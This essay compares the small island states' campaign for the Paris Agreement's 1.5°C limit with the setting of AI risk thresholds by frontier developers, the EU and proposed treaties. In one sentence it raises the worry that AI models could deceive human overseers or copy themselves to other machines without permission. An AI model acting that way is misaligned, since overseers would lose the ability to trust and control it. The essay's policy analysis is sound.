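# How small island states won the 1.5°C limit, and what it means for AI risk thresholds

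## What a temperature limit and an AI threshold are, and who sets them

The Paris Agreement is a treaty on climate change that governments adopted at a United Nations conference in Paris on 12 December 2015. Article 2.1(a) contains its long-term temperature goal. In the text that Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Paris Agreement* (2016), the parties aim at "holding the increase in the global average temperature to well below 2 °C" over pre-industrial levels, and at "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C". The two halves differ in legal force, but they apply to almost the whole world: the treaty had 194 parties on 27 January 2026, according to UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement*. (The UNFCCC is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiated the Paris one. Its secretariat publishes under the same initials.)

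The 1.5°C figure came from countries that had done very little to cause the warming. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a negotiating group formed in 1990 that now has 39 members, had asked for it since about 2008. Many of the least developed countries (LDCs), a UN-listed group of the poorest states that also negotiates on climate together, joined the demand. The major emitters, chiefly China, the United States, India and the European Union, had prepared for 2°C.

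Companies and regulators are now setting similar limits for artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards or stop. The EU has also put a threshold into law. Most states host no frontier developer but would bear the consequences of its failures, so the islands' success is an obvious precedent for them to study. However, a temperature goal limits the warming that all emitters cause together, whereas most AI thresholds trigger duties for one company when one of its models reaches a certain level.

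### How "dangerous" became 2°C

In Article 2 of the 1992 convention, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where anthropogenic means caused by people. They did not specify a concentration or a temperature. Under the rest of the article, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the world should reach that level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, without threatening food production, and in a way that lets economic development continue sustainably. The article does not specify whose food production counts. Researchers have since proposed several ways to define "dangerous", and *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a review of the clause's history, links specific examples of dangerous change to a range of possible warming limits.

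The 2°C figure dates back to the 1970s, when William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, remarked in two papers that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside anything observed over several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) quotes the passage and describes it as tangential to the papers. Nordhaus was interested in what climate change meant for the economy, as the MIT Climate Portal explains, and he measured his 2 or 3°C from the temperature of his own day, which was already above the pre-industrial level. His figure was a rule of thumb for when the climate would move outside its past range, and it didn't estimate how much harm less warming would cause or who would suffer it.

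In 1990, scientists at the Stockholm Environment Institute compared several indicators, including sea level and carbon dioxide concentration, and suggested 2°C as a limit on warming. The same report warned that ecosystems might respond in rapid and unpredictable ways beyond 1°C, so a more cautious reader could have taken 1°C as the limit.

European environment ministers then gave the number political standing in 1996, when they declared that global temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level. The European Environment Agency repeated the position that year and warned that meeting it would take a much larger effort, including in controversial areas such as energy and transport. Even 2°C was ambitious at the time, and other governments were slower to adopt it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty with binding emission cuts, contains no temperature goal.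 At the G8 summit of 2008, diplomats from the United States, the largest historical emitter, struck references to 2°C from a German draft, according to Carbon Brief.

World leaders took up the 2°C limit at the Copenhagen conference in December 2009. In the first paragraph of the *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), they recognised "the scientific view that the increase in global temperature should be below 2 degrees". Scientists can report what 2°C of warming would do, but "should be below" expresses a choice. The climate scientist Piers Forster notes in *1.5°C* that there was no full scientific assessment of what was safe at the time. The drafters presented a political decision as a scientific finding, which probably made it harder to reopen, because any government that wanted a lower number would appear to be arguing with science.

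The conference did not formally adopt the Accord. Most negotiating groups wanted to adopt it, but some developing countries objected during a closing session of nearly 13 hours, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). The 2°C goal therefore entered UN climate policy a year later, at Cancún, where countries also promised to review it.

### The lower number

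AOSIS had begun to question 2°C before Copenhagen. The journalist Robin Webster, in *A brief history of the 1.5C target*, traces the demand to 2008, when the group wanted to know whether it should argue for more ambition and commissioned scientists to find out what 2°C would mean for its members. In outline, the course of events was:

- 2008: AOSIS commissions the work from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and starts to press for 1.5°C.
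- December 2009, Copenhagen: leaders settle on 2°C, and call for an assessment by 2015 that would consider 1.5°C.
- December 2010, Cancún: governments formally adopt the goal of staying below 2°C, and agree to review whether it is strict enough.
- 2013–2015: governments carry out the review, partly through a Structured Expert Dialogue in which their delegates question scientists. It ends with the judgement that 2°C is inadequate as a safe limit.
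- December 2015, Paris: 106 countries back 1.5°C during the conference, and the number goes into Article 2.1(a).

In the compromises of 2009 and 2010, the large emitters' number was the goal, and the islands' number appeared in a promise to reconsider it. At Copenhagen that promise came in the twelfth and last paragraph. By Cancún it had moved into the paragraph that set the goal, where governments recognised the need to consider "strengthening the long-term global goal" on the basis of the best available science, in the wording that the United Nations reprinted in *Cancun Agreements* (2019). The UNFCCC secretariat's summary, *The Cancun Agreements at a glance*, includes the possibility of a 1.5°C limit in its description of the review. This was well short of what AOSIS had asked for, but governments now had to decide by a known date whether to strengthen the goal.

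A limit also needs a rule for telling when the world has passed it, but the Paris Agreement does not formally define a 1.5°C world, according to the Met Office, Britain's weather service. The Met Office uses 1850–1900 as the pre-industrial period. Climate scientists usually average temperatures over 20 years, so that one hot year does not count as a breach. With this method, they would confirm a crossing roughly ten years after it had happened.

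Still, everyone in the argument was talking about the same quantity. Delegates from Tuvalu and China could disagree over whether the limit should be 1.5°C or 2°C while meaning the same thing by a degree. Negotiators over AI have no shared quantity like this.

### AI thresholds and red lines

An AI capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires specified safeguards or a halt. An AI red line is stricter because it marks a use, behaviour or level of capability that its proponents want to prohibit outright. The EU AI Act's ban on using AI to give citizens a "social score" is a red line on a use. A ban on training models above a certain size would be a red line on capability, or at least on a proxy for it.

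People worry that AI models could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, deceive human overseers, or copy themselves to other machines without permission. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) stress that such abilities grow out of the same progress that makes models useful. A system that can write better code might also write code to replicate itself. There is no obvious gap between useful and dangerous levels of ability, so somebody has to decide where to set the threshold.

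Frontier AI developers mostly set their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's 2026 safety documents have two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers significant help with known kinds of weapons, and the upper one, called CB-2, covers novel weapons. Both companies take outside advice, but each can revise its thresholds without anyone else's consent.

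Governments tried to turn this habit into a general practice at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies there promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below those thresholds. At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Many of the companies published frameworks, which varied widely in detail, but the governments' declaration in Paris contained no thresholds.

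The EU went further than the summits by writing a number into law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it, though the developer can try to rebut this. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, so the total measures how much computing went into training the model. Developers above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold only determines who has these duties. Even under this binding law, developers are the first to propose how much risk is acceptable, because the Commission's July 2025 code of practice, which helps companies comply, leaves them to define their own risk tiers and justify which risks they will accept.

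Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for going beyond this with a treaty. Most of them also use training compute. Compute comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so an inspector has some chance of detecting and counting it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as an initial filter for identifying models that need closer examination.

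The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulating at 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. Some proposals also have an upper tier, or red line, above which training or development would be prohibited. Bilge would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" level, which they describe in words, until adequate means of safety and control exist.

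Compute thresholds, unlike temperature limits, also need regular updating, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A fixed number of FLOP therefore corresponds to more ability each year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months, and Miotti and Wasil want states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so. AOSIS could campaign for the same 1.5°C from 2008 to 2015, but states that campaigned for 10^23 FLOP over seven years would end up defending a threshold that corresponded to more capable models than when they began. Such states therefore seem to have good reason to argue about the capability or the risk itself, and to treat compute as a detail for experts to update.

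### One threshold from definition to consequence

Arguing about the capability itself brings its own difficulties, and OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is a convenient case. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, it works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI names the harm that it wants to prevent. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
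2. It describes the ability that could lead there. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by carrying out a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help.
3. Staff test the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group looks at the results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides which level applies.
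4. The level determines the duty. At High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it must also have them while it is still developing the model.

OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time in September 2026, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. It began releasing the model that month with restrictions on its cyber abilities. Even the top level therefore sets conditions on how the company proceeds, and can still allow release.

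Most of the technical doubt concerns the third step. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to the wording of a test can alter a model's score considerably, and that nobody can foresee every ability that might prove harmful. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has stated that evaluations cannot yet be used to certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti has also pointed out that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer exam questions about biology very well and still be of little use to a novice who wants to make a weapon.

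Righetti would deal with this by designing tests that would persuade a policymaker on their own, such as a randomised trial of whether an AI helps non-experts get further towards a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers supply positive evidence of safety. The difference matters a good deal to anyone outside the company, because Righetti's approach requires somebody to run an expensive study before anything stops. If the developer had to wait until it had made its case, as Miotti and Wasil propose, an outside state could ask to see the evidence without needing its own laboratory.

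### What a limit on an outcome leaves open

The Paris goal does not give any particular government a particular duty when the world's average temperature approaches 1.5°C. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, each party prepares its own "nationally determined contribution", a plan for its emissions that it intends to achieve. The treaty does not divide the remaining warming among the parties, so a government can keep to its plan while the world misses the goal.

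AI thresholds have roughly the opposite gap. A company that has adopted one knows fairly precisely what to do when its model reaches the level, but its competitors have no obligations under it. If ten developers each have a model slightly below High, no safeguard requirement applies to any of them, although the world may well be in more danger than if one developer had a model slightly above it. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a competitor's release can loosen OpenAI's own rule.

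The nearest AI equivalent of 1.5°C would be a ceiling on the total risk of catastrophe from all developers together. Nobody can measure that risk the way thermometers measure warming, and an agreed figure might mean very little without some way to check it. The treaties proposed by Bilge and by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would bind every developer, like a law, but they would limit what each developer may build rather than the total that all of them build. For a state without frontier developers, "a lower AI threshold" could therefore mean several things. Persuading one company to lower its own threshold is the easiest to specify, but it would cover the least of the danger.

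### Acceptable to whom

Temperature limits and AI thresholds both raise the problem of choosing a level. At 1.5°C few coral reefs would escape harm, and at 2°C virtually all tropical reefs would be at severe risk, according to Forster's summary of the research. The Met Office says the sea would rise about 10 centimetres more at 2°C than at 1.5°C. The governments of a large continental country and a low atoll can accept all of these figures and still disagree about the limit, because the atoll may be too low to withstand another 10 centimetres. Forster concludes that the only acceptable limit is the one humanity collectively decides on.

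Richard Betts, a Met Office scientist quoted by Carbon Brief, compares 2°C to a speed limit. The danger at a given speed depends on the car, the road and the weather, so the authorities use judgement to pick one simple number that balances the advantages and disadvantages of speed for road users as a whole. The analogy is good, but it also shows the difficulty, because a driver in a hurry and a pedestrian will choose different limits, and "as a whole" obscures whose judgement set the number.

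The range of possible answers is wider still for AI. OpenAI's "severe harm" begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of a tenth of the world's population, if humanity could eventually recover. No experiment could show which of these is the right level of harm to start worrying about. A frontier developer earns revenue from releasing a model but would bear only part of the damage if the model caused a disaster, and most of the people in danger have no share in the company.

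States without frontier developers would not necessarily all choose a stricter line. Some may care more about cheap access to capable models than about a small chance of catastrophe, and a strict threshold could deny them that access. Poorer countries were not united over temperature either. Webster notes that China and India declined to support 1.5°C at Copenhagen, and that some people blamed Tuvalu for splitting the developing countries. But the climate talks gave the exposed states an occasion to state their preference and have it recorded next to the less strict limit. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies agreed to define AI thresholds with input from "trusted actors", but the only governments they named were their own home governments.

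## How the small islands formed a coalition and kept it together

Most of the exposed states had very few people to send to UN climate conferences, where many negotiations run in parallel. Many island governments sent only one or two delegates, who could each follow only one meeting at a time. Even sending that many strained small budgets because the venue changes from one conference to the next, according to an E-International Relations overview of the islands' diplomacy. The islands responded by negotiating together.

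### An alliance without an office

Twenty-four island states, led by the Maldives, Vanuatu and Trinidad and Tobago, founded AOSIS in 1990. This was before formal negotiations on the climate convention began, so the group was well prepared for them. Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012), in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, count this head start among the reasons for its influence. The members had little else to bargain with, since even combined they had less than 1% of the world's land, people, economic output and greenhouse gas emissions.

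AOSIS has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter (Wilkinson and Gmeiner, 2025, *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight*). It is led by a chair and two vice-chairs, who are ambassadors to the UN in New York and come from the group's three regions. The chair rotates; Grenada held it at Copenhagen and the Maldives at Paris, and Palau holds it now. The United Nations page about the alliance lists Palau's mission in New York as the contact address, and one of the chair's support staff is also the mission's administrative officer, according to AOSIS. This arrangement costs members almost nothing, and no country has to hand over authority to a new institution.

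A group like this risks losing knowledge each time the chair changes. Advisers preserve some of it. One senior adviser worked for AOSIS from 2012 to 2018, when it was chaired first by Nauru and then by the Maldives, so he was present for the whole negotiation of the Paris Agreement.

Common positions save the most labour. Once the members agree on one, a single negotiator can speak for 39 countries in one room while colleagues cover other rooms. A country with only two delegates can then rely on the other members' delegates to represent it, provided it can accept the agreed position.

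Members also hire expertise they lack at home. Tuvalu's chief negotiator for many years was Ian Fry, an Australian-born former Greenpeace activist, and Betzold and colleagues observe that the most active members tend to be those that bring in skilled outsiders like him. By the time of Paris, Fry was also representing the LDCs, so he could argue the same position through two groups. The Potsdam scientists whom AOSIS commissioned in 2008 similarly provided outside technical expertise.

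Finally, AOSIS gained permanent places in the UN process. The Bureau, which helps run the yearly climate conference, had reserved its seats for the five UN regional groups until the small islands won one of their own. They later won seats on the boards of several climate funds. These seats put an islander in some important meetings regardless of how many delegates the islands could send that year. At the Paris conference, the French hosts gave an even more central role to James Fletcher, the St Lucian minister leading the Caribbean group. They asked him to help find consensus on the most contentious parts of the text. He had to chair the talks on ambition dispassionately while his own country's survival was at issue, according to the summary of *The Battle for Small Island Developing States* (Fletcher, 2021).

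Abdullahi Majeed, a Maldivian minister and veteran of the talks, gave AOSIS a good deal of the credit for the Paris result. "I think we have been better organized," he told reporters in BuzzFeed News' *The People On The Front Lines Of Climate Change Actually Won Big* (2015), and he estimated that the agreement reflected 70 to 80% of the islands' issues. However, AOSIS had worked in much the same way for 25 years with less success. Macey (2020), in *The 2020 Climate Change Regime*, recalls that at many earlier conferences the big countries wrote the final deal among themselves and left out the islands' concerns. He credits much of the change at Paris to French diplomacy in the year before.

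Research on small-state influence mostly supports this modest reading. Betzold and colleagues summarise an early study by Davis, which gave four reasons for the group's success: the justice of its cause, the support of the best science, unity in the face of a common threat, and the skill of its first chair, Robert Van Lierop of Vanuatu. Betzold's own earlier work describes the islands as "borrowing" power from outside because they had so little themselves. De Águeda Corneloup and Mol stress leadership. According to Ourbak and Magnan's summary of their work in *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (2017), they find that the islands define common positions, often speak with one voice, and build coalitions with other governments and with campaigners. (Ourbak worked on France's dialogue with low-lying countries before Paris, so he is well informed but probably sympathetic.) In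 all these accounts, the organisation let the islands use advantages that came from elsewhere, above all from their exposure to the sea. A group with the same structure but without those advantages might have achieved very little.

### How 39 countries stayed together

Some members are more exposed than others. The Maldives, Kiribati and Tuvalu consist entirely of low atolls and could cease to exist as states, while Belize and Cuba face serious coastal damage but may be able to adapt. Their economic interests also differ. Papua New Guinea, Suriname and Guyana have large tropical forests and wanted payment for preserving them. Singapore has one of the world's great harbours, so it cares about any rule on shipping fuel. It is also rich, while nine other members are among the least developed countries.

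Theories of negotiation give two opposite predictions for such a group as its agenda grows. More topics provide more occasions to disagree, but they also make it easier to trade, because a member can give way on a topic that it cares little about in return for support on another. Betzold and colleagues tested this by going through the written submissions that AOSIS and its members made to the UN climate talks between 1995 and 2011. Among other things, they counted how many of the references to cutting emissions and to adapting to climate change came from the group as a whole:

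| Period | Cutting emissions: share made for the group | Adaptation: share made for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 71% | 89% |
| 2001–2005 | 72% | 64% |
| 2006–2011 | 19% | 43% |

Only four members sent in their own views on cutting emissions in the middle period, but 23 did in the last one. Most of them were repeating or extending the group's position, so the increase does not suggest that the coalition was breaking up. AOSIS wanted developed countries to cut their emissions by at least 40% by 2020, and most of the individual submissions included the same target, although the Maldives asked for 45%. The islands seem to have learned that several governments making the same point have more influence than one spokesman.

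Members disagreed about forests, and AOSIS never made a group submission on the subject. At a meeting in Bonn in August 2009, Tuvalu and Papua New Guinea openly opposed each other over how to count emissions from land use. Tuvalu also wanted to keep payments for avoided deforestation out of the carbon market, while Papua New Guinea and several others wanted them in. Members split over shipping and aviation too. Singapore wanted the specialised UN agencies for those industries to handle their emissions, while Tuvalu and Micronesia favoured the climate convention.

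Whether by design or not, AOSIS held together partly by leaving subjects such as forests to its members. It could do this because its shared demands required very little of most members. The islands emitted so little that a strict temperature limit mainly meant work for other countries, whereas a rule about forests determined which members would be paid.

Members also let each other ask for more than the group's joint position. A Samoan delegate told the researchers that low atolls such as Tuvalu were more vulnerable than Samoa, and that the best thing to do was "to give them their space", since people would listen more to Tuvalu.

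The Copenhagen Accord strained the group more than any of these disputes. In their 2010 submissions, Barbados, Belize, the Maldives, the Marshall Islands and Singapore wanted to carry its contents into the formal negotiations, with improvements. Cuba and Tuvalu strongly opposed using it at all, and Tuvalu called it "a fundamentally flawed document". One AOSIS delegate said in an interview that some members suspected a betrayal when others associated themselves with the Accord, but that the group had to move on and keep to its main goals.

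The coalition did move on, and it still had a single position on 1.5°C five years later. But Betzold and colleagues relied largely on public records, so the private quarrels may well have been worse than the submissions suggest.

### From the islands to a majority

The first governments to join the islands were easy to reach, because nine AOSIS members were also LDCs and could argue for 1.5°C inside both groups. African and other Asian states followed. Ourbak and Magnan say AOSIS played a critical part in winning them over, a judgment based partly on what Ourbak himself saw.

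The harder problem was the G77, the negotiating group of 134 developing countries that usually works with China. Most islands belonged to it, and so did India. When Tuvalu called for 1.5°C at Copenhagen with other islands and African states, it was asking its own negotiating partners to accept a limit they didn't want. According to an account Webster cites, Chinese delegates argued in the final hours for removing the number from the text, and President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives objected that this would mean his country's extinction.

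They split over the number because a lower temperature limit leaves less room for everybody's emissions, and the rich countries could no longer meet one on their own. By 2015 developing countries produced about 65% of the world's emissions, according to the EU's climate commissioner. The convention had given the rich countries most of the duty to lead. China and India had good reason to defend that division of duties, since they were much poorer per person and had contributed less to past warming. But it had become dangerous for the low-lying islands, because strict targets in Europe would not save them without cuts in China and India.

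AOSIS nevertheless stayed on good terms with the larger group. During talks on a new ocean treaty in April 2025, it opened its *Intervention on Arrangements for the Secretariat* (2025) by aligning itself with the statement of the G77 and China. The islands had broken with their partners over the 1.5°C limit but kept working with them on other issues, which probably made it easier for other developing countries to do the same.

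The largest of these breaks came at the start of the Paris conference. The Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group that includes bigger countries such as Bangladesh and the Philippines, broke with the G77 position and signed a declaration for 1.5°C. In BusinessGreen's *Paris climate talks*, its spokesman, Saleemul Huq, claimed that 106 of the world's 195 countries wanted the lower limit. But he didn't expect a majority to be enough. "It's a power game," he said, and he accepted that 1.5°C was not realistic in those talks.

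Published figures for the level of support vary, mostly because they measure different things:

- The figure of 106 counts countries that backed the 1.5°C limit. It comes to about 54% of the 195, and it is the best figure for the islands' own demand.
- A higher estimate from before the conference put support at more than 70% of the convention's parties, which would be about 137 countries. It included nearly all low- and middle-income countries apart from a few such as China, India, Indonesia and Brazil, so it looks more like a description of who stood on which side than a tally of endorsements.
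- The "more than 100 countries" in reports from the second week usually refers to the High Ambition Coalition, which included the EU and the United States. Neither had been among the 106.

The majority also accounted for a much smaller share of emissions than of governments. Scobie reports in *Environmental justice for Small Island Developing States* that small island developing states emit less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases. All 106 countries together emitted more, but the biggest emitters were outside the group. Its members could show that most governments wanted a stricter limit, but they could not meet it by cutting only their own emissions, so they needed at least some of the major emitters to join them.

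### The High Ambition Coalition

Accounts differ on how the High Ambition Coalition began. In a speech two days after the conference, EU Climate Commissioner Arias Cañete called it a "masterplan of Europe and its allies". He dated it to a meeting in Berlin on 17 May 2015, which he chaired with Norway's minister. Ministers or representatives of 12 other countries attended, including the Marshall Islands, Grenada and St Lucia. Others credit Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands. His negotiator Dean Bialek told the journalist Ed King that de Brum began sounding out governments in July, at a ministerial meeting in Paris.

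Both versions can be true if the EU helped to gather the ministers and de Brum then turned their meetings into a public coalition. By December he was acting as its head, and governments that wanted to join had to come to the Marshallese office and shake hands. The accounts also differ on the group's aims. Arias Cañete recalled in the speech that it had wanted a long-term goal, reviews every five years, common rules on transparency and a fair deal on finance, but he did not mention 1.5°C. According to Bialek, 1.5°C was a key aim for the Marshall Islands from the beginning, so the islands probably brought the number into a group that the EU valued for other reasons.

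The larger members joined late. The United States approached the group shortly before a preparatory meeting in November, and on 6 December its envoy dined in Paris with ministers from the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu, the EU and several other governments. On 8 December the EU announced a common position with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States joined publicly the next day, and Brazil joined before the conference ended. Brazil's decision mattered because it normally negotiated with China, India and South Africa, none of which joined, as E&E News reported in *Brazil breaks from longtime group, joins ‘ambition’ coalition*.

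Critics doubted that there was a coalition. Sethi's *Coalition led by EU and US a sham?* reports that an official from the Marshall Islands confirmed it consisted of 15 ministers. They negotiated for 91 countries between them but had joined in their individual capacities. Sethi also reported that in a closed meeting on the night after the United States joined, US negotiators resisted the 1.5°C goal and asked for wording weaker than "well below 2°C". The EU did not object. This is one newspaper's account of a private meeting, but it is specific about the options under discussion and quotes the American position directly.

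Other evidence supports this. Delegates from South Africa and China complained in City Press' *SA powers on despite exclusion from COP21's high ambition coalition* (2015), and one said most of the coalition's negotiating had taken place in the media. Even Tuvalu, which was on the list of 15 and at the Sunday dinner, denied being part of the coalition. "It's a self proclaimed group – we're not part of it," Ian Fry told King on the last evening.

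Some critics went further and saw the coalition as an American manoeuvre against the large developing countries. Bhushan (2015), in *High ambition coalition! Are you joking?*, accused the United States of playing dirty politics. The charge has some basis. India and China were resisting the five-year reviews and tougher transparency rules that the coalition wanted, and the United States was pressing India at the same time to stop insisting on different duties for rich and poor countries. That pressure looked much better coming from a coalition led by the Marshall Islands than it would have from Washington alone. But the islands themselves also wanted China and India to accept stronger commitments, for the reasons that had divided the developing countries in 2009.

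The coalition worked by changing which governments looked isolated. De Brum himself said it was not a negotiating group, which AOSIS was. Arias Cañete described the new division as "the willing versus the unwilling", and no government wanted to be among the unwilling. Bialek claims the coalition was instrumental in opening some developed countries to 1.5°C, and the timing fits. According to Sethi, the United States was still privately resisting the number on the night of 9 December, but by 12 December it had accepted a text that included it. The coalition was not the only cause, since other things happened in those three days, including concessions by the islands. Still, it had given the United States and the EU a public position that would have been embarrassing to abandon.

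### Could states without frontier developers do the same?

AOSIS's methods are cheap, and a group of states concerned about AI could copy most of them within a year or so. It would need a rotating chair with a mission in New York or Geneva, a few negotiators who speak for all members, and some technical advisers whom no member could afford alone. Such a group would fill a gap, because only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI governance, according to Natorski (2025) in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He also argues that although many companies and campaigners take part in these forums, governments still decide what goes on the agenda and into the agreed text. If he is right, attending regularly would give the group some influence, at least where governments are writing the text. It would have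 less effect on thresholds that companies write for themselves.

Suitable groups already exist. Singapore founded the Forum of Small States at the UN in 1992, and it now has more than 100 members. In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda published the *AI Playbook for Small States* through the forum's digital branch. The playbook collects members' experience of putting AI policies into practice. The African Union, the Caribbean Community and the G77 could also put forward a common position.

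So far, however, these countries have mainly asked for a share in the technology. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence of April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for things such as computing infrastructure and skills. Natorski quotes the declaration's recognition of AI's "transformative potential" and finds that UN texts on AI typically discuss risks alongside opportunities. Discussing both does little to help a government decide at what level AI capabilities become dangerous.

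This doesn't show that poorer states oppose stricter limits. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and the Philippines all joined the Seoul ministers' agreement on shared thresholds. Hardly anyone has since asked them, or their neighbours, what the thresholds should be. The islands had no number at first either, and settled on one only after the Potsdam study.

A split like the one in 2009 could easily happen in AI. China has its own frontier developers and is also the most prominent supporter of AI capacity for developing countries. A state that demanded a low threshold for dangerous capabilities would be asking for limits on Chinese and American companies while hoping for cheap models and computing power from the same two countries. The islands faced a milder version of this problem, because they depended on the major emitters for aid but did not want more emissions.

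Catastrophic AI risk also doesn't threaten an easily identified group of countries first and most, as sea-level rise threatens atolls. A pandemic that someone designed with the help of AI could kill people in California as easily as in Kiribati, and remote islands might even be somewhat safer, since they can close their borders. The loss of white-collar work might hit countries such as the Philippines particularly hard, because they earn a lot from call centres and other outsourced services, but a threshold for catastrophic abilities would do little to prevent that loss.

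The threat of cyberattack is probably the most promising basis for a coalition. In a large country, an attack on one ministry or bank leaves many others working. A small state may have a single government network, one main hospital and a couple of banks, all running on foreign software that nobody in the country can repair. Vanuatu, a founder of AOSIS, lost its government computer systems for weeks after an attack in late 2022, and officials went back to pen and paper. The attackers did not need advanced AI. A model that could carry out such attacks by itself would make them cheaper and more frequent, and small states would suffer longest because they are least able to recover.

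This exposure is less dramatic than a country disappearing under the sea, and large countries share part of it. But it is fairly specific, governments can document it with past incidents, and it applies to small states in every region. It also leads to a demand that would put little burden on the members. A poor country loses almost nothing if developers are barred from releasing a model that can break into well-defended systems unaided, just as Tuvalu lost almost nothing by asking for lower emissions. The members might also ask to see the test results for such models, or to get early warning of the flaws the models find.

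To stay together, such a group would probably have to treat access to AI as AOSIS treated forests. Some members would want open models that anyone can download and modify, others would prefer deals with particular companies, and a few would hope to host data centres. If the coalition tried to settle these differences before asking for a cyber threshold, it might never ask for one.

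## How survival became an argument that large emitters had to answer

With so little to trade, the members of AOSIS relied heavily on argument. Their main argument is older than the alliance. In 1989 the Maldives hosted a conference of small island states in its capital, Malé, where delegates declared that the world's nations had a "moral obligation" to stabilise and then reduce greenhouse gases, according to E-International Relations' *Climate Ideas as Drivers of Pacific Islands’ Regional Politics and Cooperation*.

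Over the next twenty years, island governments developed this appeal into a claim about who should decide how much warming is dangerous. It has roughly four premises:

1. The islands did very little to cause the warming.
2. They could lose their territory, and in some cases their existence as states.
3. They cannot prevent this by themselves.
4. People who face destruction because of what others are doing have a special claim in deciding how much of it is too dangerous.

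The first three premises are factual. Emissions records support the first. The second is a forecast, and Just Security counts four states, including Tuvalu, that could lose all their land to the sea. The third follows from the first, because the sea would rise almost as fast if every small island stopped emitting. The fourth premise is moral, so measurements can't settle it.

The islands had done little to cause climate change, but that counts as an argument only if it rests on a moral principle, and India could invoke the same principle to defend its room for economic growth. The islands stood apart mainly because they were more exposed to the effects of warming.

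A "special claim" could mean a veto, some extra weight, or only a right to a proper answer. Island leaders often spoke of a right to exist, which sounds close to a veto, since people don't normally weigh a right to exist against the price of electricity, but in practice they bargained. Tuvalu had wanted a limit "well below" 1.5°C. Climate Analytics' *Turning up the heat* (2015), an account by an adviser to St Lucia, reports that in Paris country after country described 1.5°C as a significant compromise that would already bring them extreme damage. So the argument from survival gives a reason to set the limit below 2°C, but not at 1.5°C in particular.

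### From a lagoon to the conference hall

AOSIS has used the slogan "1.5 to stay alive" since 2009, according to Climate Analytics (2018). The slogan tied a technical number to a consequence anyone could understand. Mohamed Nasheed, then president of the Maldives, used images to similar effect. A few weeks before the Copenhagen conference, he and his ministers held a cabinet meeting in diving gear on the floor of a lagoon, where they signed a call for emissions cuts. Webster also mentions an underwater press conference that year.

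At Copenhagen, Prime Minister Tillman Thomas of Grenada spoke for AOSIS and asked the world to protect low-lying islands. Bruno Sekoli of Lesotho, who chaired the LDCs, warned that 2°C would leave millions of people suffering from hunger, disease, floods and water shortages. A 2015 opinion piece on the progressive American news site Common Dreams quotes both men. Sekoli's warning mattered for the coalition because Lesotho is mountainous and landlocked. The survival argument now covered drought and hunger as well as drowning, so African governments could make it on their own behalf.

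Nasheed clashed with the Chinese delegation over 1.5°C in a meeting of heads of state, according to an account by the British writer Mark Lynas, reprinted in Boulevard Extérieur's *Copenhague : la faute de la Chine*. With support from the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, Nasheed asked, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" Lynas writes that the Chinese delegate took great offence, or pretended to, and that the number stayed but the wording around it made it almost meaningless.

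Lynas attended the conference as an adviser to the Maldives, so he was hardly neutral. In an article that Gang He (2010) forwarded to a mailing list, Martin Khor, a prominent advocate for developing countries, replied that Denmark had ruined the talks by holding a secret meeting of selected nations. They disagreed about who was to blame for the weak result, and Lynas could be right about Nasheed's question even if he was wrong about China.

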